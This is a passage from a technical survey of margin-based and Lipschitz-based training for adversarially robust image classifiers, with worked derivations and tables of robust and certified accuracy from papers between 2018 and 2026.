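Most of these penalties define a fragile region, the positions that count as too close to the boundary. For a support vector machine, this region is the gap between the edges. Elsayed and colleagues use a gradient to estimate each point's distance from the boundary. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, reward the average score and define no region. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, measure distance with an attack, as does a later method called DyART. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, uses scores instead.

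| Method | Points under the penalty | Measure of closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Misclassified points, and points within γ of a rival class | Score gap divided by its slope at the point |
| Olfat and Aswani | All points, however far away | Score |
| Ding and colleagues | Correctly classified points within a set distance | Length of the shortest successful attack found |
| DyART | Correctly classified points within γ, the nearest most heavily | Length of the shortest successful attack found |
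| Khazem | Points with an output margin below 1 | Score gap |

Other recent penalties concern different boundaries. *Flat oceans* (2026) keeps the inputs of ReLU units away from zero, where the units switch on or off, and *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) keeps activations away from the boundaries of learnt concepts.

### A distance from one gradient

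Elsayed and colleagues estimate the input margin by pretending that the network is linear near each training point. Let f_y be the score of the correct class, f_j the score of a rival, and g = f_y − f_j the gap between them. The boundary between the two classes is where g is zero. For a small move δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ,

where the gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast the gap changes with each input value. If the approximation were exact, reaching the boundary would require ∇g(x)·δ = −g(x). This is the problem of the distance to a hyperplane again, with ∇g(x) in place of w, so the formula for linear classifiers gives the estimated distance:

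R(x) = (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖\*.

R(x) is negative when the rival class has the higher score. The penalty is max(0, γ − R(x)), and Elsayed and colleagues either sum it over the rival classes or take the largest value. The penalty is any shortfall from γ if the point is correctly classified, and the distance back to the boundary plus γ if it is misclassified.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the gap is w·x + b up to its sign, where w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The gradient has the same size everywhere, so the approximation is exact and the estimated distance is |w·x + b|/‖w‖\*. A hard-margin support vector machine maximises the smallest such distance over the training set, measured in the Euclidean norm. The total penalty is zero exactly when every training point is on its correct side of the boundary and at least the target distance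 γ from it. Many hyperplanes achieve this when γ is small. As γ rises, fewer do, until γ equals half the width of the hard-margin solution's margin and only that solution is left. For any larger γ, no hyperplane brings the penalty to zero.

In a network, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the input is a single number, the boundary is at zero, and the score rises with a slope of 10 up to x = 1 and a slope of 0.1 after that. At x = 2 the score is 10.1 and the gradient is 0.1, so dividing the score by the gradient gives an estimated distance of 101, while the true distance is 2. The formula overestimates the distance wherever the score flattens out around the data.

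Training on this penalty also requires the derivative of a gradient, which takes a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this by treating the denominator as a constant during each update and recomputing it before the next. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this made almost no difference to accuracy, and training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy alone. But with the denominator held fixed, an update can lower the penalty only by raising the score gap. Multiplying all the last layer's weights by a constant can raise the gap, but the denominator grows by the same factor when it is recomputed, so the distance doesn't change.

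### The results of 2018

Elsayed and colleagues tested their networks with two attacks. The fast gradient sign method shifts every input value by ε in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss. The iterated version takes several smaller steps within the same limit. They ran each attack as a white-box attack and as a black-box attack, in which the perturbations come from a different network, trained with cross-entropy.

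On MNIST, cross-entropy and margin networks both classified 99.4% of clean digits correctly. Under a black-box attack with ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, the cross-entropy network scored 67% and the best margin network 90%. On CIFAR-10, both kinds scored about 90% on clean images, and the best margin network scored about 14 points higher than the cross-entropy network under the iterated black-box attack at the same ε. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, both kinds scored about 78% on clean images. Under the white-box single-step attack at ε = 0.1, the margin network scored 44% and the cross-entropy network 33%.

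The penalty also helped with wrong labels, a problem closer to the one Cortes and Vapnik introduced slack to handle. When Elsayed and colleagues replaced 80% of the MNIST training labels with random other digits, the best margin network classified 96.4% of test digits correctly, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy. With only 68 training digits, a margin network was about 3.7 percentage points more accurate than cross-entropy.

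These results were encouraging for their time, but the attacks were weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 is more than three times the 8/255 that later became common, yet the undefended ImageNet network classified a third of the images correctly. A single-step attack evidently misses most of the damage this budget allows. Most of these networks were also trained with the penalty on some hidden layers, so the gains don't isolate the effect of the input margin. Ding and colleagues, who reviewed this and similar methods, wrote that none had achieved strong robustness, and researchers later tested defences of this kind with much stronger attacks.

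### Targets in the thousands

The settings for CIFAR-10 are odd. Elsayed and colleagues tried targets of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. They also tracked the average estimated distance from the inputs to the boundary, which on test images was about 100 for the margin network and about 70 for the cross-entropy network. The paper gives neither the norm nor the pixel scale of these two figures. For comparison, a completely black image and a completely white one of this size are the following distances apart:

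| Norm | Pixel values from 0 to 1 | Pixel values from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 255 |
| Euclidean | 55 | 14,134 |
| ℓ1 | 3,072 | 783,360 |

With pixel values from 0 to 1, every target is larger than the distance between any two images in all three norms. With values from 0 to 255, the same is true of every target in the maximum norm and of the 20,000 target in the Euclidean norm. The limit on distance from the boundary is lower still, because any image becomes uniform grey if each value changes by at most half the range, and the grey image can belong to only one class. An image of any other class is therefore no farther from a boundary than half the maximum distance in the table, which also rules out the 10,000 target in the Euclidean norm. All the targets could be achievable only in the ℓ1 norm with values from 0 to 255.

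Whatever the scale, the hinge term max(0, γ − R) is almost never zero. The tracked distances are absolute values, so none is negative. If they average 100, at most 2% can exceed 5,000 and at most 0.5% can exceed 20,000. This assumes that the tracked distance and the target use the same norm. For nearly every image, then, the hinge term equals γ − R. Because the target γ is a constant, raising it from 5,000 to 20,000 doesn't change the gradient for these images, except through a cap that Elsayed and colleagues put on the loss to keep training stable.

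The remaining penalty rewards the average distance. It pushes an image already far from the boundary as hard as one almost on it, whereas a support vector machine ignores any point beyond its margin. The penalty most resembles a support vector machine in the regime Tanay and Griffin studied, where a very small C puts every training point on the sloping part of the hinge. The rise in average distance from 70 to 100 is therefore expected from this training, but it doesn't show that the images nearest the boundary moved away from it. The distances are also linear estimates, so a few flat spots in the score can inflate their average.

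### Rewarding the average on purpose

Olfat and Aswani chose the average deliberately. For a classifier with score h(x), they minimise

average loss − μ · (average of yᵢh(xᵢ)),

where μ sets the strength of the reward. The added term is linear and never saturates, so a point gains from a higher score however high its score already is. It rewards scores rather than distances, which for a linear classifier makes sense only because the objective also contains the usual penalty on ‖w‖².

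The new term changes how much weight a support vector machine gives each training point. In the ordinary soft-margin solution, points beyond their edge have weight zero. With the new term, every point has at least μ/(1 + μ) times the largest weight allowed. At μ = 1, even the most distant point has half the weight of the worst violator. As μ grows, the weights become equal. For classes of the same size, w then points from one class centre to the other, as it does in a support vector machine with a very small C.

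Olfat and Aswani give an example in which this helps. Half of the positive examples are at (10, 0), and the others are at (1, 2) or (1, −2) with equal probability. The negative examples are mirror images through the origin. In a small sample, all the nearby positive points may happen to be at (1, 2), and all the nearby negative ones at (−1, −2). The hard-margin solution without an offset is then w = (0.2, 0.4), which keeps these points 2.24 from the boundary but misclassifies every later example at (1, −2). With a suitable μ, the solution is w = (11/15, 2/15). The nearest training points are then 1.34 from the boundary, but points at (1, −2) are on the correct side, at a distance of 0.63. The average distance over the training set rises from 3.4 to 5.6. The classifier improves even though its smallest training margin shrinks, because the far points provide information about the direction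 of the boundary that the near points don't.

The evidence from real data is thin. Olfat and Aswani trained linear support vector machines to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using a tenth of the training data. Under perturbations of size 1.0, their method classified 98.3% of test digits correctly, compared with 97.9% for adversarial training and 92.1% for the ordinary Euclidean penalty. The classifier with the Euclidean penalty was probably poorly tuned, though, since it got only 94% right even under perturbations of size 0.01, while Chen and colleagues reached 99.95% on clean images of the same two digits with a support vector machine. Olfat and Aswani also formulated their method for networks but left testing it on them for later.

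Guo and Zhang (2021) report in their survey, *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, that training networks to increase the average margin gives poor accuracy on clean inputs, because a few extremely robust examples dominate the average. Penalizing only the smallest margin makes training slow, because each update uses only one example from the batch. Most methods compromise by giving small margins extra weight. Olfat and Aswani themselves suggest a hinged version of the average margin that ignores points beyond a set score.

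### Why a fixed budget can shrink a margin

Adversarial training, the most common defence, searches for the perturbation of size at most ε that causes the most loss on each training example, then updates the weights to reduce that loss. Its objective doesn't include the margin, and Ding and colleagues showed that reducing this loss doesn't necessarily move the boundary farther from the example.

For a correctly classified example, let L(r) be the rival class's score minus the correct class's score after the worst perturbation of size r. The input margin is the r at which L reaches zero. Suppose L(r) = r − 1, so the margin is 1, and the training budget is ε = 3, where L is 2. An update that changes the function to L(r) = 0.5r − 0.25 lowers the training loss from 2 to 1.25 but also halves the margin to 0.5. This can happen because the training loss depends only on L(3), and the boundary is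 much closer than 3.

For training on the score gap, their theorem covers three cases. If ε equals the example's current margin, lowering the worst loss within ε increases the margin. If ε is smaller than the margin, the update raises a lower bound on the margin. The boundary stays beyond ε but may move closer to the example. If ε is larger than the margin, the update raises only an upper bound, as in the example above, and the margin can increase or decrease. A single ε for the whole training set will be too large for some examples and too small for others.

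Max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, therefore gives each example its own budget, equal to the example's current margin. The objective is

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · (ordinary loss on misclassified examples),

where the sum runs over the correctly classified examples, d(x) is the input margin, and β balances the two parts. The threshold d_max plays the part of γ.

The difficulty is how to increase d(x) by changing the weights, when d(x) is itself the result of a search. The solution is to look at the boundary point. If the network's score gap is smooth and distance is Euclidean, a small change in the weights moves the boundary by

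−(change in L at the boundary point) / (slope of L at the boundary point).

The slope is positive there because L is rising through zero, so lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point moves the boundary away from the example. Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result of the same kind for ReLU networks, which are not smooth.

This formula is the same ratio that Elsayed and colleagues use for their updates, but evaluated at the boundary instead of at the training example. This removes the error caused by treating the denominator as fixed, because the omitted term is proportional to the score gap, which is zero at the boundary. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten also no longer looks like an improvement, because the gap there stays zero.

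In practice, each training step runs projected gradient descent on every correctly classified example, with the example's last known margin as the budget. It then searches along the direction found until the prediction just changes. The perturbed example goes into the batch only if the perturbation is shorter than d_max. Misclassified examples go in unperturbed. The loss on the batch is cross-entropy, because the raw score gap gave unstable gradients.

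To test whether the method does what the theory predicts, Ding and colleagues tracked the Euclidean margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After adversarial training with a fixed budget of 2.5, some images had margins above 2.5, but 37.8% still had margins below 0.05. After MMA training with a threshold of 3, the share below 0.05 was 20.4%, which is smaller but still large.

### What MMA scored

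The next table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations in the maximum norm. Ding and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 320 attacks, ten of them on the network itself and the rest transferred from other networks.

| Training method | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 |
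| Adversarial, ε = 16/255 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 |
| Adversarial, ε = 24/255 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.2 |

MMA's main advantage is that it tolerates a poorly chosen threshold. Training with a fixed budget of 24/255 reduced accuracy to chance, while MMA trained well with a threshold of 32/255, which no network in the comparison came close to satisfying. According to the theory, large budgets hurt because they exceed the margins early in training, and a further test supports this. When Ding and colleagues raised the budget gradually from zero to 24/255, the network reached 58.4% accuracy on clean images and 41.1% at 8/255.

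At 8/255, MMA beat ordinary adversarial training by less than a point. TRADES, which adds a separate robustness term to the ordinary loss, beat MMA by almost six points, with about the same clean accuracy. So measuring each example's margin did not produce the most robust network at the time. At 16/255 and above, MMA was slightly ahead of TRADES, but adversarial training with a fixed budget of 16/255 was more robust than both and had much lower clean accuracy.

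The white-box attacks used to test MMA missed some perturbations, which bears on how far to trust the measured margins. Without an extra cross-entropy term on clean images, MMA with a threshold of 32/255 scored 53.7% at 8/255 under the white-box attacks alone, but 46.3% once Ding and colleagues added transferred attacks. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who borrows perturbations from elsewhere. The white-box attacks seem to have fallen short because the loss had become very flat around the data, which also weakened the attack used in training. Adding the cross-entropy term made the loss steeper and cut the difference between the two scores to about three points. Ding and colleagues doubt that gradient masking explains the networks' robustness, because on the first 100 test images an attack that uses no gradients never succeeded where the gradient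 attacks had failed.

### Work since 2025

DyART is the most direct successor. Brooks and colleagues describe it as a more complicated version of the loss of Elsayed and colleagues, and they list the differences. It starts with ordinary training, so that most examples are correctly classified before the penalty begins. It measures the margin R with the fast adaptive boundary attack, which repeats the linear approximation until it reaches the boundary. It replaces the hinge with exp(−αR)/α for examples with a margin below γ. DyART uses the exponential because moving the boundary away from one example can bring it closer to another. A hinge pushes equally hard on every example within γ, whereas the exponential pushes e^(αγ) times harder on an example at the boundary than on one about to reach γ, so the closest examples take priority when such conflicts arise.

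In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also set a budget for each example, but in fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a single-step attack. They vary the budget between 4/255 and 12/255, with smaller budgets for examples that the network classifies with low confidence. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, they cut the budget to 4/255 for only the least confident thirty-second of each batch. Clean accuracy rose by 1.06 points and accuracy under projected gradient descent by 0.47 points. The full method reached 59.3% at 8/255 under a 50-step attack, compared with 55.4% for the previous best fast method. They give an explanation close to that of Ding and colleagues, which is that most low-confidence examples are misclassified and that large perturbations of them make the network learn spurious cues. Measuring confidence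 takes much less computation than running an attack, but it is a cruder guide to distance from the boundary, since a network can be confident about an image that lies close to it.

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) seems to recommend the opposite. To save computation, it mainly perturbs examples with output margins close to zero and leaves the confident ones alone. The two proposals conflict less than they appear to, because MMA already does some of both. It ignores examples beyond its threshold, gives small perturbations to those near the boundary, and does not perturb misclassified ones.

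Other recent work focuses again on the network's output. *PENEX* (2025) trains networks with an adapted form of the exponential loss from AdaBoost, an older method that combines many weak classifiers. It promotes large margins and estimates its penalty parameter during training, so nobody has to set it by hand. It aims to improve accuracy on new data.

Khazem's method, margin and consistency supervision, adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss. The first is 0.1 · max(0, 1 − m)², where m is the output margin, or score gap. The second is 0.5 times a measure of how much the predicted probabilities change when random noise and blur are added to the image. The first term encourages a large score gap and the second encourages scores that change slowly as the image changes. A large gap with a small slope implies a large distance to the boundary. Unlike the hinge in the 2018 CIFAR-10 experiments,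 the first term does fall to zero, which happens once m reaches 1. Even without the penalty, the average output margin on test images was 2.31, well above that target.

On CIFAR-100, the method raised a standard network's accuracy from 63.4% to 69.2% on clean images and from 20.0% to 24.6% on images with synthetic corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Part of the gain on corrupted images may come from the noise and blur used in training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by only 0.8 points on weather effects and 1.3 points on digital corruptions, which were unlike the corruptions used in training. The margin term alone helped only slightly. In a test with another architecture on CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 75.5% to 75.9%, while the consistency term alone raised accuracy to 76.2% and the two together raised it to 77.7%.

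Khazem also reports that the average output margin rose from 2.31 to 3.64 while the estimated sensitivity of the scores fell from 4.87 to 3.52, which more than doubled the ratio of margin to sensitivity. The paper gives the same two margins for two different architectures, so at least one pair is probably mislabelled. A higher ratio would mean a greater distance from the boundary if the sensitivity were a worst case, but Khazem estimates it by averaging over ten random perturbations per image. For a linear score on an image of 3,072 values, a random move typically changes the score about 55 times less than an equally long move in the most effective direction. The method's stated purpose is robustness to corruptions, and Khazem did not test it against adversarial attacks.

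## The view that a margin counts only when divided by a bound on sensitivity

Khazem measured the average sensitivity of the scores, but an attacker looks for the direction in which they change fastest. On the certification view, an output margin proves something about robustness only if it is combined with an upper limit on how fast the scores can change. Guo and Zhang likewise write in their survey that the margin and this limit jointly guarantee robustness.

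The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network had an output margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A second network, with a known bound on its sensitivity, had an output margin of only about 0.34, yet provably no change of up to 0.24 could alter its prediction.

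### From an output margin to a certified radius

The bound on sensitivity is a Lipschitz constant. Let F be the function that turns an input into its list of class scores. F has Lipschitz constant L if the Euclidean distance between the score lists of any two inputs is at most L times the Euclidean distance between the inputs.

Suppose the network predicts class y for an input x, with output margin M, and someone perturbs x by a move of length r. Let a be the resulting fall in the score of y and b the rise in the score of some rival class. The whole score list moves by at most Lr, so a² + b² ≤ L²r². Under that condition a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and it is then √2·Lr. The rival can catch up only if a + b is at least M. So no perturbation shorter than

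certified radius = M / (√2·L)

can change the prediction. The argument covers every rival, because each one starts at least M behind. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove the result in this form.

With M = 4 and L = 1, the radius is 4/√2, or about 2.83. The smallest change in the scores that uses up the margin lowers the score of y by 2 and raises the rival's by 2. That moves the score list by √8, which is also about 2.83.

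The factor is √2 when both inputs and scores are measured in the Euclidean norm, 2 in the maximum norm, and 1 in the ℓ1 norm. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the theorem for general p-norms.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version. Let L₀ be a Lipschitz constant for the part of the network below the last layer. A perturbation of length r changes the gap between classes y and j by at most L₀‖w_y − w_j‖r, where w_y and w_j are the last layer's weights for the two classes. The certified radius is the smallest value of the gap divided by L₀‖w_y − w_j‖ over all rival classes j. This equals the Euclidean margin at the last hidden layer, divided by L₀. A linear classifier has only a last layer, so L₀ is 1 and the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary.

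### The cost of a loose limit

Any valid L gives a true guarantee, but an L that is too large gives a radius too small to be useful. Finding the smallest valid L is intractable for a large network, so researchers usually multiply the constants of the layers instead. For a layer of weighted sums, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. For ReLU, the constant is 1.

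The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants overestimates the network's constant whenever one layer shrinks the directions that the next one stretches. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 2. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Together the layers multiply both coordinates by 0.2, so the product is 20 times too large.

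Such errors compound with depth. If the calculation overestimates each of ten layers' constants by a factor of 1.5, the product is too large by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The radius of 2.83 falls to about 0.05, although the network hasn't changed.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the bound was on a small network for handwritten digits. With ordinary training, the product of the layers' constants was about 40 times larger than the steepest slope they could find anywhere, though their search may have missed steeper places, so the true factor could be lower. Using the slope near each image instead of the steepest one gained only another 13%, and the resulting distance was still 1.8 times shorter than the perturbations that DeepFool found. Nearly all of the loss thus came from multiplying the layers' constants. The median certified radius was 0.012.

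### Lipschitz-margin training

Lipschitz-margin training remedies this by putting L into the training loss. An example has a certified radius of at least γ if the score of its correct class exceeds every other score by √2·γL. The method therefore adds √2·γL to the scores of all the wrong classes before computing the cross-entropy. With L = 1 and γ = 1, the added amount is 1.41. An example with an output margin of 4 is then treated as having a margin of 2.59, and an example with a margin of 1 is treated as misclassified.

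Training can reduce this loss by raising the margin or by lowering L. Rescaling the last layer doesn't help an example reach its target, because the handicap scales with the margin.

The method recomputes L at every update by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by a layer's weight matrix and then by its transpose, rescales the result, and repeats. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. Since the weights change only slightly between updates, one repetition per update is enough, and this takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

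For a two-class linear classifier, the sharper version of the method minimises the worst-case loss when each input has its own perturbation budget γ, using cross-entropy instead of the hinge loss. γ directly sets the distance that training is meant to protect, whereas the disturbance that a given C covers is known only after training. For a network, the handicap is at least as large as the damage that any perturbation of length γ can do, so the training loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial training minimises a lower bound, because its attack may miss the worst perturbation.

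γ sets a trade-off in the way that 1/C does. With γ = 0, training is ordinary. If γ is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, as Tsuzuku and colleagues point out. It has L = 0, so there is no handicap, and no perturbation ever changes its answer. This corresponds to the solution w = 0 that Xu and colleagues' penalised problem has when the disturbance is too large.

On the digits, the method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. This guaranteed distance is slightly larger than 0.97, the median perturbation DeepFool needed against the ordinary network. The product of constants was only 1.4 times the steepest slope found, so training had made the network smoother and the bound much tighter.

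Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer network on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The table gives the network's percentage accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for small perturbations that cause misclassification, at several limits on the perturbation's Euclidean length.

| Training method | Clean | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
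| Parseval network | 98.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| Spectral norm regularisation | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 17.7 |

Parseval networks and spectral norm regularisation both limit how far the weight matrices stretch their inputs, but neither requires a margin. Networks trained with either method were no more robust than those trained with weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues also attribute this to batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the activations and can undo a limit on the weights. Their method includes those layers in the bound L.

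The attack was modest, with 100 steps from a single starting point, so the robust accuracies may be too high. The certificates are far more conservative. The median certified radius was only about 0.03, while more than half the images were still classified correctly under the attack at 0.5. When Tsuzuku and colleagues simplified some layers and set γ to 0.1, the median radius rose above 0.08 and accuracy dropped to 86%.

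### Networks with a constant of one

Most later work fixes L at 1 before training starts. If no layer can stretch a distance, neither can the whole network. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide every weight matrix by its largest singular value. But the matrix then shrinks vectors in most other directions, and over many layers the differences between scores shrink too, leaving small margins. Orthogonal matrices, which are the rotations and reflections, avoid this problem because they preserve every length.

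Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint. Parseval networks add a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which only brings W close to orthogonal, so L is not exactly 1. Other methods train an unconstrained matrix θ and use exp(θ − θᵀ) as the layer's weight matrix, which is orthogonal for any θ. For a two-by-two matrix, θ − θᵀ has one free number, and the exponential is the rotation by that angle. One can also change the optimiser so that every update keeps the weight matrix orthogonal.

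The choice of nonlinear function also matters, because ReLU discards the differences between negative numbers. A plain stack of length-limited ReLU layers can reproduce the absolute value function only with a flatter slope, even though that function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Designers therefore prefer functions that preserve slopes, such as sorting the activations in small groups or taking absolute values. Adding each layer's input to its output also solves the problem. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with these added connections can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded region.

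In principle, the constraint need not reduce accuracy. For any boundary between two classes, an input can be scored by its distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and reproduces every prediction, and its certificate equals the input margin. Losses in accuracy come from demanding wide margins on real data, from the difficulty of optimising constrained layers, and possibly from model size, since some theorists argue that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters.

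Attention layers, the central component of the transformers behind current language models, don't fit this scheme. They multiply the input by itself, so their sensitivity grows without limit as the input gets larger. Researchers have built modified attention layers with bounded sensitivity, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

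With L fixed, the loss function sets the trade-off between accuracy and radius. A common choice subtracts an offset m from the score of the correct class, divides all the scores by a temperature t, computes the cross-entropy, and multiplies the result by t. An offset of √2·γ corresponds to a target radius of γ. As t approaches zero, the loss becomes

max(0, m − M),

which is a hinge loss on the output margin M. When t is very large, the loss is almost linear in the scores, so it rewards the average score gap, much as a support vector machine does when C is very small. According to Brau and colleagues, a larger t improves certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy. Some newer losses also reduce the pressure on examples that already exceed the target, which brings them closer to a support vector machine's indifference to points beyond its edge.

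The effect of a Lipschitz penalty on clean accuracy depends on the data. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) adds such a penalty to a small network, in one version with a support vector machine on top. The penalty reduced clean accuracy by 2.66 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.12 points on MNIST.

### Certified scores in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It cannot exceed the network's accuracy under attack, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, because no attack can succeed where a proof rules it out.

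The highest deterministic scores for Euclidean perturbations come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. They train the network with updates that keep its orthogonal matrices orthogonal. They also replace convolutions with shifts of some activations by one position in the image, because they prove that a single-channel convolution preserves all lengths only if it is a shift, up to a change of sign. These two choices made networks with one or two billion parameters practical, while most earlier ones had well under 100 million.

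The table gives their figures for CIFAR-10, in percent, with pixel values from 0 to 1. BRONet (2025) is the strongest earlier network, and AOL dates from 2022. "Generated" means training also used synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Clean | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
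| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

AOL introduced the temperature into the loss, and its results show the effect of a strong preference for wide margins. Its clean accuracy is 13 points lower than that of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, but its certified accuracy at the largest budget is almost 6 points higher. Making LipNeXt larger without extra data also raised clean accuracy and lowered certified accuracy at the two larger budgets. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and the generated images largely removed it.

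On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters classified 57.0% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a budget of 36/255. BRONet with generated images reached 52.3% and 40.7%. For a budget of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network with the same architecture and size but a longer target radius. It classified 41.0% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier network of this kind. Raising the budget about sevenfold thus lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

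These budgets are small. A perturbation of length 36/255, or about 0.14, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about two thirds of one of the 255 colour steps. An ImageNet input usually has about 150,000 values, so a perturbation of length 1, spread evenly, also changes each value by about two thirds of a step.

For the maximum norm, the best method depends on the perturbation budget. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At smaller budgets, such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the leading methods train ordinary ReLU networks so that a separate verification program can prove their predictions stable.

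Randomised smoothing gives certificates for any network, including transformers. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the network's predictions. Brau and colleagues show that this also amounts to dividing a margin by a bound on sensitivity. If the noise has standard deviation σ, applying the inverse normal distribution function to a class's vote share gives a score that changes at a rate of at most 1/σ as the input changes. A winner with 90% of the votes and a runner-up with 10% give a certified radius of about 1.28σ. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, because the vote shares are estimated from a finite number of samples. Each prediction also takes hundreds or thousands of passes through the network.

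### Distance to the edge of a linear region

A global sensitivity bound L must hold where the network is steepest, even if that is far from any image. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, instead derive a guarantee from the network's behaviour near each input.

Each ReLU unit is either on or off at a given input. The input space therefore divides into flat-sided regions within which no unit switches and the network is exactly linear. The formula for the distance from a point to a hyperplane then gives two distances from an input x. The first, d_D, is the distance to the decision boundary that the local linear formula implies. The second, d_B, is the distance to the nearest edge of the region, where some unit switches.

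If d_D is at most d_B, the implied boundary point lies inside the region, where the formula is valid, and d_D is the exact input margin. Otherwise the network's prediction might change just outside the region, so only d_B is guaranteed. The smaller of the two distances is therefore always a certified radius. Singla and Feizi (2019) derived the same minimum in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*.

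This corrects the linear estimate of Elsayed and colleagues, which is d_D alone. In the earlier example, the boundary is at zero and the score has a slope of 10 up to x = 1 and 0.1 beyond it. At x = 2, d_D is 101 but d_B is 1, so the certified radius is 1, which is below the true distance of 2. At x = 0.4, d_D is 0.4 and d_B is 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.4, which equals the true distance. At x = 0.8, the true distance is 0.8, but the certified radius is only 0.2 because the edge at x = 1 is that close.

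In ordinary networks the regions are tiny, so these guarantees are close to worthless. Croce and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the cross-entropy for each training example:

λ · [max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)].

Here d_D is negative for a misclassified example, and γ_B and γ_D are separate targets for the two distances. In practice the penalty covers several of the nearest edges, because moving only the closest one makes training slow.

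To find out whether both terms are necessary, they trained some networks with the full penalty and others with only the d_D term, and chose pairs with similar test error. For each network, they bounded the average distance to the decision boundary over 1,000 test images. The lower bound comes from Wong and Kolter's certification method, and the upper bound is the average length of the perturbations that a Carlini-Wagner attack found.

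| Data and number of hidden layers | Full penalty: proved | Full penalty: attack | d_D only: proved | d_D only: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 0.20 | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 1.15 |

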